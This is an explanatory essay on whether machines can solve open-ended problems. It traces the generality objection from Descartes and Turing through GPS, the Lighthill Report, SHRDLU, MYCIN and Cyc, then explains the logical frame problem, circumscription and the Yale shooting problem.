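# Can machines solve open-ended problems? The generality objection and the frame problem

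## What the objection claims

The generality objection is the claim that machines can solve fixed kinds of problems but not open-ended problems in general. Its proponents usually grant that machines beat people at arithmetic and chess, but say that machines lack people's breadth. Someone who plays chess can also find the light switch in an unfamiliar house, or notice that the host is upset and drop the subject, without being prepared for each task separately. The objection applies most directly to artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build machines that can do what people do by thinking, but it is about three centuries older than the computer.

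### Descartes and the universal instrument

The French philosopher René Descartes raised the generality objection in Part V of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He thought a machine could be built to ask what you want when touched in one spot and cry out that you are hurting it when touched in another. But he could not conceive of a machine that would arrange its words in different ways to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. He made the same point about action, arguing that machines might do some things as well as people or better but would inevitably fail at others. He described reason as a "universal instrument which can be used in all kinds of situations", whereas a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action, and he concluded that no machine could hold enough arrangements to deal with everything that happens in life.

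The philosopher Michael Wheeler (2008) shows in *God's Machines* that Descartes's objection covers machines that can adapt and even learn a little, not just crude clockwork with one fixed response wired to each stimulus. In Descartes's physiology, vapours flow through the nerves and reshape the brain as they pass, so a body can do this without any help from reason. A Cartesian machine is therefore a collection of special-purpose parts, some of which improve with experience at their own tasks. Descartes doubted that any such collection could be large enough.

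Descartes also stopped short of claiming a proof. His phrase is *moralement impossible*, which the standard English translation gives as "for all practical purposes impossible". Wheeler, following the Descartes scholar John Cottingham, reads the passage as a bet about what anyone could build, which science might prove wrong. Wheeler also questions the word "universal". In ordinary speech, "all kinds of situations" means a great many situations, not every possible one, and human reason has gaps of its own. The weaker reading is the fairer standard for machines, since it requires a general problem-solver to cope with only about as wide a range of situations as people do.

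### Turing and the traffic lights

Alan Turing (1950) explained in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that a digital computer is universal. With enough storage and the right program, it can imitate any machine that moves in steps between distinct states, so, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to build a new machine for each new process. A machine therefore doesn't need a separate organ for each action. This leaves open whether anyone could write a program for coping with life in general. Turing considered the objection that nobody could, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour.

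A driver may have the rule of stopping at a red light and going at a green one, but this rule doesn't cover a fault that makes both appear together. He may decide that stopping is safest, but that decision may cause another difficulty later. Turing agreed that it appears to be impossible to provide rules of conduct for every eventuality, "even those arising from traffic lights". He said that people seem to reason from this that anyone who lived entirely by a rule book would be a mere machine, that nobody has such a rule book, and that people are therefore not machines.

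The conclusion does not follow, because even if everything that lives by a rule book is a machine, some machines may have no rule book. Turing suspected that people miss this gap because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can be aware of and act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The inference works better if the argument refers to laws of behaviour instead, because every machine obeys such laws, so a creature without them could not be a machine. But the premise then becomes that people have no complete laws of behaviour, and no amount of observation could establish that. Turing had put a small program on the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work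 out from its replies how it would answer an untried number. If an observer can fail to find the laws of so small a machine, the failure to find laws for people is little evidence that there are none.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* identifies another mistake in the argument, which compares what a person *ought* to do with what a machine *will* do. The contrast disappears if we compare what each will do. Laws settle the behaviour of both in a deterministic world, and neither has complete laws in an indeterministic one, since a computer can take input from a random source.

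Turing's answer defends the possibility that people are machines, but he conceded that nobody could write down rules of conduct for every case. A good deal of later AI consisted of attempts to write such rules.

### A chess move and a pot of tea

To make a legal move in chess, a machine needs only the rules, the position on the board and a few facts about earlier play, such as whether the king has already moved. The rules define every kind of move, and a short procedure can check whether a given move is legal.

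The other job is to make tea in a stranger's kitchen. The goal is less definite than it sounds, because there may be no milk, or the host may mean peppermint by "tea". Nobody could list all the possible moves, which include opening cupboards, asking questions, and boiling water in a saucepan if the kettle is broken. The relevant facts might include a smell of gas, or a baby asleep in the next room when the kettle is one that whistles. Success depends on what the host is glad to drink.

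An open-ended problem leaves at least one of four things unsettled at the start: the goal, the possible moves, the relevant facts or the test of success. Philosophers have argued most about the relevant facts. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a 2021 New Atlantis review of a book by the computer scientist Erik Larson, uses the example of a coffee mug. The reviewer can say any number of true things about his mug, such as that it would break if it fell from the window, weighs less than Saturn and played no part in the French Revolution. But when a draught blows in, the only relevant fact is that the mug can hold down paper.

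Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, drew up a stricter list for the closed end of the scale. Simon, one of the first people to write AI programs, called a problem well structured to the extent that it has these features:

- a definite criterion for a solution, and a mechanical way to apply it;
- a "problem space", that is, a scheme of description that covers the starting state, the goal and every state the solver might reach or consider on the way;
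- a representation of the moves, including moves that the solver might consider but may not make;
- a representation of any knowledge the solver could acquire about the problem;
- where the problem involves acting on the outside world, a completely accurate account of how the world will respond;
- a practicable amount of computation and search for all of this.

Simon denied that these criteria mark a sharp boundary. Choosing one chess move can count as a well-structured problem, but playing a whole game does not by most of the criteria, because the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. An architect designing an original house starts without a definite test of success, and any list of possible materials might have to be extended (Simon's own list includes ice and camel's hides). The boundary also depends on the solver, because solvers differ in how much searching they can do.

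His most useful remark for judging machines is that the world hardly ever supplies a well-structured problem, and that people give problems that structure when they prepare them for a solver. A vending machine can make tea because an engineer has already settled the cup, the water, the buttons and the price. So when a machine succeeds at something that looks open-ended, it is worth finding out how much of the work people did beforehand. Researchers on human thinking have had a similar worry about their own field. In *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, Vinod Goel (1992) observed that many of the field's results came from puzzles and games, which most people feel are different from open-ended real-world problems.

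### Symbolic systems and learning systems

A symbolic system is a program that works by explicit rules over sentence-like representations, usually written by people. The medical program MYCIN, for example, used many rules to infer from symptoms and laboratory results which bacterium was making a patient ill. The method is attractive because one stated fact can serve many purposes. *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, a 1971 lecture that John McCarthy did not write up until 1986, gives the example that colliding objects make a noise. A program could use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain a noise, or explain why there was none. McCarthy, a founder of AI and of its logical branch, wrote that it had been obvious since 1958 that AI programs lacked generality, and that in 1986 the problem was "almost as unsolved as ever". A small addition to the idea of a program often meant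 rewriting the whole program. MYCIN could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body.

A learning system is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets by working through data. The best-known kind is the neural network, a large set of simple units in which each unit's activity raises or lowers the activity of others. The parameters are the strengths of the connections between units, and training changes them to improve the network's outputs. Turing proposed a similar approach in 1950, suggesting that people program a child's mind and educate it rather than program an adult's. He expected that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the pupil. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text and usually get further training in following instructions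 and in reasoning. A learning system does run on explicit rules in one sense, since exact arithmetic governs every unit and every adjustment. But that arithmetic is the same whatever the subject, and it contains no instructions about cups, tea or traffic lights. Anyone who says that rules cannot produce generality therefore needs to specify which rules they mean.

### Four claims under one name

People who raise the generality objection may be asserting any of four things:

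1. No machine of any design could be general.
2. No system that works by explicit rules could be general.
3. Generality would cost more computation than anyone could supply.
4. The systems that exist at present are not general.

If no machine could be general, then neither rule-based machines nor present ones could be, but neither of these narrower claims implies that no machine could be general. The claim about resources differs from the others because it allows that a suitable program might exist and denies only that anyone could run it. The philosopher Ned Block's imaginary creature, known as Blockhead, illustrates the difference. It is controlled by a gigantic look-up table with a response for every input it could distinguish at every stage of its life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Blockhead seems logically possible, but the number of entries grows so quickly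 that it is physically impossible. Descartes's worry about too many organs is closer to the claim about resources than to the claim that no machine could ever be general. Turing set the resource claim aside when he chose to ignore considerations of speed.

Showing that no machine could be general requires an argument that applies to every machine, including those nobody has built. A record of failures is not enough, however long. Turing thought that most confident claims that a machine will never do X rest on such a record. People have seen thousands of machines, each made for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and they conclude that all machines must be narrow. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English. A single general machine would refute the claim. If human beings are machines in the sense of obeying laws of behaviour, they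 are already a counterexample, so a defender has to explain what people have that no machine could have.

Failures of rule-based systems are evidence for the claim about explicit rules, provided that they come from serious attempts and share a cause, and that someone can explain why more rules would not help. A rule-based system that copes with situations its designers did not foresee would count against the claim. The success of a learning system would not, and some critics of rule-based AI would take it as support.

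The claim that deciding what to do takes too much computation has to be tested by measurement or mathematics. The test is how fast the work of deciding grows as the system comes to know more. If it grows too fast for any foreseeable computer, the claim stands. A method that finds the few facts it needs without going through all the rest would count against the claim. Cheaper computing would also count against it to some extent, but has no bearing on whether explicit rules could suffice in principle.

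The remaining case is present systems, where the evidence is how they perform on problems nobody prepared them for. This evidence goes out of date. When The New Atlantis published its review in 2021, the newest language model it discussed was OpenAI's GPT-3. The review's conclusion may have been correct for the systems of that year, but it cannot settle what is true of later ones.

A single result is weak evidence for or against any of these claims. Descartes granted in 1637 that a machine might outdo people at a particular task, so the objection already allows for success at one task, especially if people closed the problem first. A single failure may only show that the machine lacked a working arm or one piece of information, and people also fail at ordinary tasks. The claims concern a range of problems, so testing them requires a range of problems, including unfamiliar ones.

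The frame problem became the best-known test case because it turns a complaint about breadth into a specific question for a designer. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were using logic to describe actions and found that stating what an action changes does not settle what it leaves unchanged. This is the logical frame problem. Philosophers drew from it the wider relevance problem, which is how any system can limit its thinking to what matters when anything might matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. A spoon in the cup moves too, but the teapot does not. The newly bare patch of shelf matters if the robot's job is to clean the cupboard, but not if it is to make tea.

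## Hand-built systems and the step from closed domains to open ones

In 1957, twelve years before McCarthy and Hayes described the frame problem, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon started work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program they hoped would solve many kinds of problems. It relied on a general method of reasoning and very little knowledge. Later builders of symbolic systems put more of their effort into language, expert knowledge or common sense.

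### The General Problem Solver

GPS grew out of the Logic Theorist, an earlier program whose techniques worked only for proving theorems in logic. *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) explains how they separated the problem-solving method from the subject matter. A problem for GPS consists of objects and operators. An object is a state of affairs, such as a position in chess or a line of a proof. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. Solving the problem means finding a sequence of operators that leads from the object you have to the one you want.

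The main method is means-ends analysis, which they illustrate with a father taking his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance. A car changes distance, but his car won't start. It needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and he can telephone the shop. GPS does the same sort of thing with three types of goal:

- **Transform one object into another.** GPS compares the two, picks the most important difference and sets itself the goal of reducing it. It then compares the result with the target and carries on.
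- **Reduce a difference.** GPS uses a "table of connections", which lists the operators that affect each kind of difference, and sets itself the goal of applying one of them.
- **Apply an operator.** If the object doesn't meet the operator's conditions, GPS sets itself the goal of transforming it into one that does.

A small puzzle illustrates the whole procedure. A monkey is in a room with bananas hanging out of reach and a box elsewhere on the floor. Rapaport (2001), in *G.P.S. (continued)*, reproduces the puzzle's specification from a 1971 textbook by James Slagle. The specification lists three places on the floor (place 1, where the monkey starts; place 2, where the box starts; and the place under the bananas) and four operators.

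| Operator | Conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | none | the monkey is at a chosen place on the floor |
| Move box | the monkey is on the floor, at the box's place | the monkey and the box are both at a chosen place |
| Climb | the monkey is at the box's place | the monkey is on the box |
| Get bananas | the box is under the bananas and the monkey is on it | the monkey is holding the bananas |

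Finally, it lists three possible differences and ranks them by difficulty: what is in the monkey's hand (hardest), where the box is, and where the monkey is (easiest). The solution then goes as follows:

1. The monkey's hand is empty and should contain bananas. "Get bananas" changes what is in the hand, so GPS tries to apply it.
2. Both of its conditions fail. The position of the box is the harder difference, so GPS deals with that first and tries to move the box under the bananas.
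3. "Move box" requires the monkey to be where the box is. GPS applies "walk", which takes the monkey to place 2.
4. The monkey can now move the box, which puts them both under the bananas.
5. The monkey still isn't on the box, so GPS applies "climb".
6. Both conditions of "get bananas" now hold, and the monkey gets the bananas.

This is only the successful path. Slagle's table of connections marks every operator as worth trying for every difference, so a real run could include false starts.

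Slagle had already done a great deal before GPS started. He had decided that the box would bear the monkey's weight, that the monkey could move it, and that nothing else in the room was relevant. He had to see that the box was useful before he could include "climb" as an operator. Even the ranking of differences gave GPS a hint. If the monkey's position had ranked above the box's, GPS would have tried to put the monkey on the box first, and then had to get it down again to move the box.

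Newell and colleagues acknowledged this division of labour. GPS had a fixed core, and a person had to add the objects, operators and differences for each new subject. They called the program general because the same core could deal with different subjects. In trigonometry, for example, GPS proved that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, using 33 goals and subgoals. The researchers had "some hope" that it might handle everyday common-sense thinking.

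George Ernst and Newell eventually tried GPS on eleven kinds of task, including the monkey puzzle, symbolic integration and parsing sentences, and described the work in *GPS* (1969). This breadth counts against Descartes's picture of a machine that needs a separate part for every action. But a person had written the specification for each task, so the results provide little evidence about whether a machine could formulate problems as well as solve them. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent much of the next thirty years trying to overcome the inflexibilities that kept GPS and related programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

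### Ten options and twenty steps

Means-ends analysis is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that often helps but doesn't guarantee a solution. GPS needed heuristics because trying every possibility works only for small problems.

If a problem takes 20 steps to solve and there are 10 options at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time. In general, n options at each of r steps give nʳ sequences, and this rapid growth is called the combinatorial explosion.

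A heuristic can reduce the number of options or the number of steps. If it rules out seven of the ten options at each step, 3²⁰ sequences remain, or about 3.5 billion, and the same computer can check them in under four seconds. GPS also had a planning method, which first solved a simplified version of the problem and then used that solution as a series of intermediate goals. If these goals split the 20 steps into four stretches of five, the computer has only 4 × 10⁵, or 400,000, sequences to check.

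However, a heuristic may discard the only option that works. GPS could also produce plans that were impossible to carry out, as it did with its first plan in one of Newell and colleagues' own examples. And good heuristics tend to contain knowledge of a particular subject. The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham gave the example of travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh via London, which is sensible advice for using British railways but would be no help in Peru.

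### Lighthill's argument

Needham was commenting on the period's best-known attack on AI. Britain's Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of the field, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The Council published his survey, with several responses by Sutherland and others, as the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

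Lighthill blamed much of the field's disappointing progress on a failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. He was particularly concerned about knowledge, because the more facts a system has, the more ways there are to combine them. A thousand facts make about half a million pairs and 166 million triples. He thought this would defeat any general system that had to organise a large body of knowledge for itself.

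He also thought heuristics were a poor solution, because they came from people. Problem-solving programs worked "when and only when" their programmers had put in a substantial amount of human knowledge about the particular subject, so their success depended on human intelligence. Chess programs, for instance, judged positions by a formula that human players had devised. General problem-solving programs had too many possibilities to consider and had always performed disappointingly on actual problems.

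### SHRDLU and the table of blocks

Some researchers thought that a recent program, SHRDLU, had changed the situation. Terry Winograd built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and described it in 1971 in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*. SHRDLU answered questions, carried out orders and accepted new information, all typed in ordinary English. Sarah Lawrence College's *SHRDLU the Robot* describes a simulated table strewn with coloured blocks of various shapes and sizes, and a simulated robot arm to move them. SHRDLU could answer questions about the past as well as the present, give reasons for its actions, and query an order that was ambiguous or impossible.

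SHRDLU worked in a microworld, a small artificial domain whose objects, properties and actions people had listed beforehand. That list supplied much of what the program needed to understand a sentence. For example, the order "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean that the pyramid is already on the block and should go in the box, or that the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. SHRDLU could settle the question by checking its record of the table. If the record showed no blue pyramid on a block, there wasn't one. The same check is much less reliable in an office or a kitchen, where something may be missing from the record only because nobody wrote it down.

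Lighthill admired SHRDLU but did not think it would extend to a much wider subject, where he said the combinatorial explosion would be a severe obstacle. SHRDLU needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a tabletop, and he noted that this subject was restricted enough for the program to resolve ambiguities by proving theorems.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, objected that SHRDLU was not an isolated achievement, since it drew on ten years of earlier work. He thought its ways of combining different kinds of knowledge were quite general, even if each piece of knowledge had limited use. For example, a program can use grammar and meaning together at every stage of reading a sentence, whatever the sentence is about. He had a point about the technique, but anyone applying it to hospitals would still have to write down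 what there is in a hospital, with no clear point at which the list would be complete.

### What the replies established

McCarthy was one of Lighthill's sharpest critics. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he replied that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. The 1959 paper on GPS supports him, describing problem-solving as a battle against "a space of possibilities that keeps expanding". McCarthy also argued that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. A person has to pick out the relevant information and divide the problem into parts, just as a machine does. This limits Lighthill's argument, because people face the same explosion and somehow cope, so the explosion alone can't show that machines never will.

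Sutherland thought it did not matter that heuristics came from people, because the science lay in finding out how to express and use them. This defends the research well but is a weaker answer to the generality objection, which is about what the machine can do when nobody has supplied the heuristics. He conceded that "no solution is in sight" to the problem of getting a program to create its own, and said that nobody could yet know how much heuristics could achieve with very large bodies of knowledge.

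Narrow systems were useful. Lighthill himself praised DENDRAL, a program that worked out the possible structures of a chemical from measurements of its fragments. He attributed its success to the detailed chemistry its builders had put into it. But a defender of the generality objection can accept DENDRAL's success, because Descartes had already granted that machines might beat people at particular tasks.

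Lighthill reported a widely held view that highly general systems able to learn from a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and that turned out to be about right. His argument against general machines was weaker. Everyone agreed that unguided search was hopeless, and he pointed out that the guidance had so far come from people, but he gave no reason why a machine could never acquire it another way. The report still did a lot of damage to AI in Britain, where the academic establishment and the funding body lost confidence in the field for almost a decade.

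### MYCIN and the cholera patient

If human knowledge made programs work, an obvious plan was to give them more of it. MYCIN, the medical program, shows how far this could go within one specialty. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, reports that when people used it as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts on bacterial diseases who had to work in the same way.

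McCarthy then describes what happens if you tell MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines. It recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of untreated diarrhoea long before the course ended.

MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but it had no concept of illness or death. Adding a rule about diarrhoea in cholera patients would have fixed the error in the example, but MYCIN still couldn't have worked out, as a doctor can, that a treatment is no good if the patient dies before it works. MYCIN also had no way to compare two patients, which would have made it hard to modify the program to learn from its cases. When Legionnaires' disease appeared after the program was finished, MYCIN could only respond to the name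 of the new bacterium with "unrecognized response".

McCarthy called such systems brittle, meaning they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually can't detect when a problem is outside it. He wrote that MYCIN did reasonably well "provided the user has common sense". A physician would know to look elsewhere for how to treat the diarrhoea, so the test scores depended partly on people using the program only where it worked.

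### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to give machines the ordinary knowledge that systems like MYCIN lacked. His earlier programs had made promising discoveries in mathematics and then stopped making progress, and he concluded that they needed much broader knowledge. In his new project, Cyc, people would enter that knowledge by hand.

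Lenat (1995) gives examples of the facts his team wrote, such as that nobody can eat while asleep, that you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Facts like these rarely appear in textbooks or encyclopedias because every reader already knows them, so the team had to think of them and put them into logic.

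*Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a history of the project by Yuxi Liu, who writes that Lenat expected Cyc to start learning for itself once it knew enough, by reading ordinary text and carrying out its own scientific experiments. This plan was a direct answer to the complaint that people had to supply everything, and it makes Cyc a fairer test of the symbolic approach than a program like MYCIN.

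In 1986 Lenat thought that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. It had about a million rules and assertions by 1994 and eventually about 30 million, which Liu's *Cyc* reports took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That works out at less than $7 and about eight minutes each, so the difficulty was never the money or time needed to add an individual fact. Cyc grew to more than a hundred times Lenat's minimum without reaching the point at which it would take over its own education.

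In 2016, after 31 years, Cyc's makers, however, told MIT Technology Review for *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* that the system was ready for practical use. Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and that there is still no evidence of its general intelligence. He also complains that Lenat's company, Cycorp, was secretive, which makes his conclusion harder to check. The lack of public evidence doesn't prove that Cyc lacked general intelligence, but a company with a generally intelligent machine to sell would have had good reason to demonstrate it at some point in forty years.

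Even sympathetic observers saw Cyc as an experiment rather than a solution. Stephen Wolfram (2023) called it magnificent in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, and thought it had shown the need to go beyond logic alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did not expect anyone to replace language models with Cyc, but argued in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done".

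Cyc is the best evidence from this period for the claim that explicit rules cannot produce generality. It was a serious attempt, and it ran long enough that a shortage of facts is a less convincing explanation for its failure. More facts might not have helped, because although knowledge can cut down a search by ruling options out, every new fact is also one more thing to consider. Thirty million assertions form about 450 trillion pairs, almost all of them useless for any given question. Cyc's builders divided the assertions into separate contexts, partly to limit this problem, but they had to draw the divisions themselves. Still, Cyc was one design by one group, and its failure doesn't prove that every system of explicit rules would fail.

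### Who formulated the problem

The amount of work that goes into formulating a problem is easiest to see in a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The computer scientist Saul Amarel studied how the formulation of this puzzle affects how efficiently a machine can solve it. One good formulation records only how many missionaries and cannibals are on the first bank, and which side the boat is on. That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, several of which break the rules, and a computer can search the rest almost instantly. The person who chose this formulation has already noticed that the weather, the width of the river and which missionary is which don't matter.

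McCarthy wanted a machine to do more of this part. In his notes *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972), he looked for a formulation that would let a program accept the puzzle roughly as a person hears it, which is a much harder task than searching 32 combinations.

Sutherland made a related point in defence of robotics. Before people give a machine its input, they do an enormous amount of processing without noticing, and he thought only a machine that dealt directly with the real world would reveal that processing. Researchers had not realised how messy most images are until they tried to get machines to interpret real scenes.

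One of Lighthill's favourite successes, an automatic landing system, also depended on hidden work. It used only conventional engineering and landed large aircraft more reliably than human pilots. McCarthy replied that the system had radio signals giving the plane's exact position and a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. A machine landing on an unprepared dirt strip without radio would need to find the strip, distinguish it from a road, and watch out for cows, potholes and mud. The landing system didn't have to detect such obstacles because the people who ran the airport kept the runway clear for it.

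## The frame problem in logic

The specification of the monkey puzzle tacitly assumes that the box stays put when the monkey walks. The rule for walking doesn't mention the box, but the solution works only if the box is still at place 2 when the monkey gets there. GPS didn't need a rule stating this, because applying an operator changed only the listed items in the description. A system that reasons in logic can conclude only what follows from its premises, so it needs a premise that implies the box stays put.

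McCarthy and Hayes (1969) ran into this difficulty in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a course of action would achieve its goal. Logic appealed to them partly because it can express incomplete knowledge, for example that a block is in either the house or the garden.

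### The situation calculus

Their formal language, the situation calculus, deals with three kinds of thing:

- A **situation** is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could describe one fully, so the program only has some facts about it.
- A **fluent** is anything whose value can differ from one situation to another, such as the colour of a block or whether it is raining in a particular place. McCarthy borrowed the word from Isaac Newton.
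- An **action** leads from one situation to another. The expression result(*a*, *s*) stands for the situation you get by doing action *a* in situation *s*.

Situations can be hypothetical. Mr Smith can think about the situation in which he has sold his car for $250, and work out enough about it to refuse the offer. A program can compare possible actions in the same way before choosing one.

McCarthy and Hayes tried the language on a telephone call. The caller has a telephone and a directory, the directory lists the other person's number, and the other person is at home. The caller looks up the number and dials it. McCarthy and Hayes wrote these facts as premises, along with rules for the effects of looking up and dialing a number, but the premises didn't imply that the two people would end up talking. They didn't rule out that looking up the number would make the telephone vanish, or that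 the other person would no longer be at home. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding to the rule about looking up numbers that the caller still has the telephone afterward and the other person is still at home. They admitted that these additions were "quite ad hoc".

### Painting and moving a block

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a simpler example with two effect axioms, which are rules for what an action changes:

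1. After paint(*x*, *c*), the colour of *x* is *c*.
2. After move(*x*, *p*), the position of *x* is *p*.

Block A is red and in the house in the initial situation, S0. Someone paints it blue, which leads to S1, and then moves it to the garden, which leads to S2. We expect a blue block in the garden. Axiom 1 implies that the block is blue in S1, and axiom 2 implies that it is in the garden in S2, but neither axiom connects its colour in S2 with its colour in S1.

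In logic, a conclusion follows only if it is true in every model of the premises, meaning every way things could be that makes the premises true. In one model of these premises, the block turns blue when someone paints it and then turns green on the way to the garden. This is absurd, but it breaks neither rule, so it doesn't follow that the block is blue in S2. In another model, the block stays blue, so it doesn't follow that it is green either, and the program can't determine its colour.

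The obvious remedy is to add frame axioms, which are rules for what an action leaves alone:

3. If the colour of *x* is *c*, it is still *c* after move(*y*, *p*).
4. If the position of *x* is *p*, it is still *p* after paint(*y*, *c*).

Axiom 3 implies that the block, which is blue in S1, is still blue in S2. Axiom 4 doesn't affect the block's final position, which the move determines, but without it the program couldn't infer where the block was in S1.

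Two extra rules are manageable, but the number grows quickly. With M actions and N fluents there are M × N action-fluent pairs, and most actions don't change most fluents. Suppose a robot has 100 actions and 50 fluents, and each action affects two fluents. Of the 5,000 pairs, 200 need effect axioms and the other 4,800 need frame axioms. *Lecture 1* of a tutorial on the situation calculus (Soutchanski, 2025) puts the worst case at twice the number of pairs, or 10,000 here, because a yes-or-no fluent can need one axiom for staying true and another for staying false.

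A person has to think of all 10,000 sentences without leaving any out, and the system then has to reason efficiently with them. Both tasks are harder than storing the sentences, which a computer can do easily. Adding one more fluent, such as temperature, could require another hundred sentences or more. Lenhart Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, quotes Hayes's feeling that there should be "some economical and principled way" to state what an action changes without listing everything it doesn't.

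McCarthy and Hayes suggested one solution borrowed from programming languages, where an instruction such as "location := garden" changes one variable and leaves the others as they were. Most symbolic programs have used some version of this method, which McDermott later called the "sleeping dog" strategy. It is fast and often works well, but it can miss side effects, such as the spoon that moves with the cup. McCarthy and Hayes had noticed that some parts of a situation change independently only in some circumstances, and they left the idea undeveloped.

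### Why ordinary logic cannot state the law of inertia

Instead of thousands of separate frame axioms, researchers wanted to state a single principle, the law of inertia: things stay as they are unless something changes them. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor later questioned even this, because whether most things stay the same depends on what you count as a thing.)

The law is false without its exceptions. If every fluent keeps its value after every action, a red block stays red when someone paints it blue, which contradicts axiom 1. An exception for painting is not enough, because moving a block into a pot of paint can also change its colour. Bleach and fire would need exceptions too, and the list has no obvious end. Even with a complete list, the program would have to prove that no exception applied before it could conclude that a block had kept its colour.

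The underlying difficulty is that ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If ten premises imply that the block is blue, they still imply it when you add an eleventh about a pot of red paint. Under the law of inertia, however, the program should conclude that the block is blue and withdraw that conclusion if the premise about the pot is added.

People often draw conclusions that they drop when they learn more. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of a student who typically meets his adviser on Thursdays. He can't prove that next Thursday will be typical, but he has no reason to think otherwise, so he expects a meeting. If he hears that his adviser will be out of town all week, he stops expecting it. A logic that allows new information to cancel old conclusions is called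 non-monotonic.

McCarthy's non-monotonic method was circumscription. To apply it to the frame problem, he introduced the idea of an abnormality, written Ab, and stated the law of inertia like this:

If *f* holds in *s*, and not Ab(*f*, *a*, *s*), then *f* holds in result(*a*, *s*).

In words, a fact survives an action unless that combination of fact, action and situation is abnormal. This rule is not much use by itself, because the program still can't prove that anything is normal. Circumscription therefore keeps only the minimal models. A model is minimal if you can't get another model of the same axioms by removing some of its abnormalities without adding new ones. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model.

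Suppose someone moves a red block from the house to the garden. The block's position changes, so every model must include an abnormality for its position. Nothing requires an abnormality for its colour, so the minimal models don't contain one, and it follows that the block is still red. If we later add an axiom that moving a block into paint changes its colour, the conclusion no longer follows in those cases, and we don't have to rewrite the law of inertia.

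### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, who were at Yale University, tested this method on a very short story. Fred is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits a while and then shoots Fred. They used four axioms:

1. Fred is alive in S0.
2. The gun is loaded after anyone loads it.
3. If someone shoots while the gun is loaded, Fred is dead afterwards, and there is an abnormality in his being alive with respect to that shot.
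4. A fact that holds before an action still holds afterwards, unless it is abnormal with respect to that action.

Fred should obviously die. But the axioms have two minimal models, and he survives in one of them:

| Situation | Intended model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | Fred is alive | Fred is alive |
| S1, after loading | Fred is alive, the gun is loaded | Fred is alive, the gun is loaded |
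| S2, after waiting | Fred is alive, the gun is loaded | Fred is alive, the gun is not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | Fred is dead | Fred is alive |
| The only abnormality | Fred's being alive, with respect to the shot | the gun's being loaded, with respect to the wait |

You get the intended model by working forwards and assuming at each step that everything is as normal as possible. Loading the gun doesn't affect Fred, so he is alive in S1. Waiting affects neither Fred nor the gun, so he is alive and the gun is loaded in S2. Axiom 3 then requires an abnormality, and the shot kills him.

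You get the unwanted model by working backwards. If the shot involves no abnormality, Fred is alive in S3. By axiom 3, the gun then can't have been loaded in S2. But axiom 2 implies that it was loaded in S1, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. By axiom 4, that requires an abnormality.

The axioms give no reason why waiting should unload a gun, but they don't rule it out, and circumscription excludes only avoidable abnormalities. At least one abnormality is unavoidable here, because the shot involves one if the gun is still loaded in S2, and the wait involves one if it isn't. Each model has exactly one, so both are minimal. Only what is true in both models follows from circumscription, so it doesn't settle whether Fred is alive or dead in S3.

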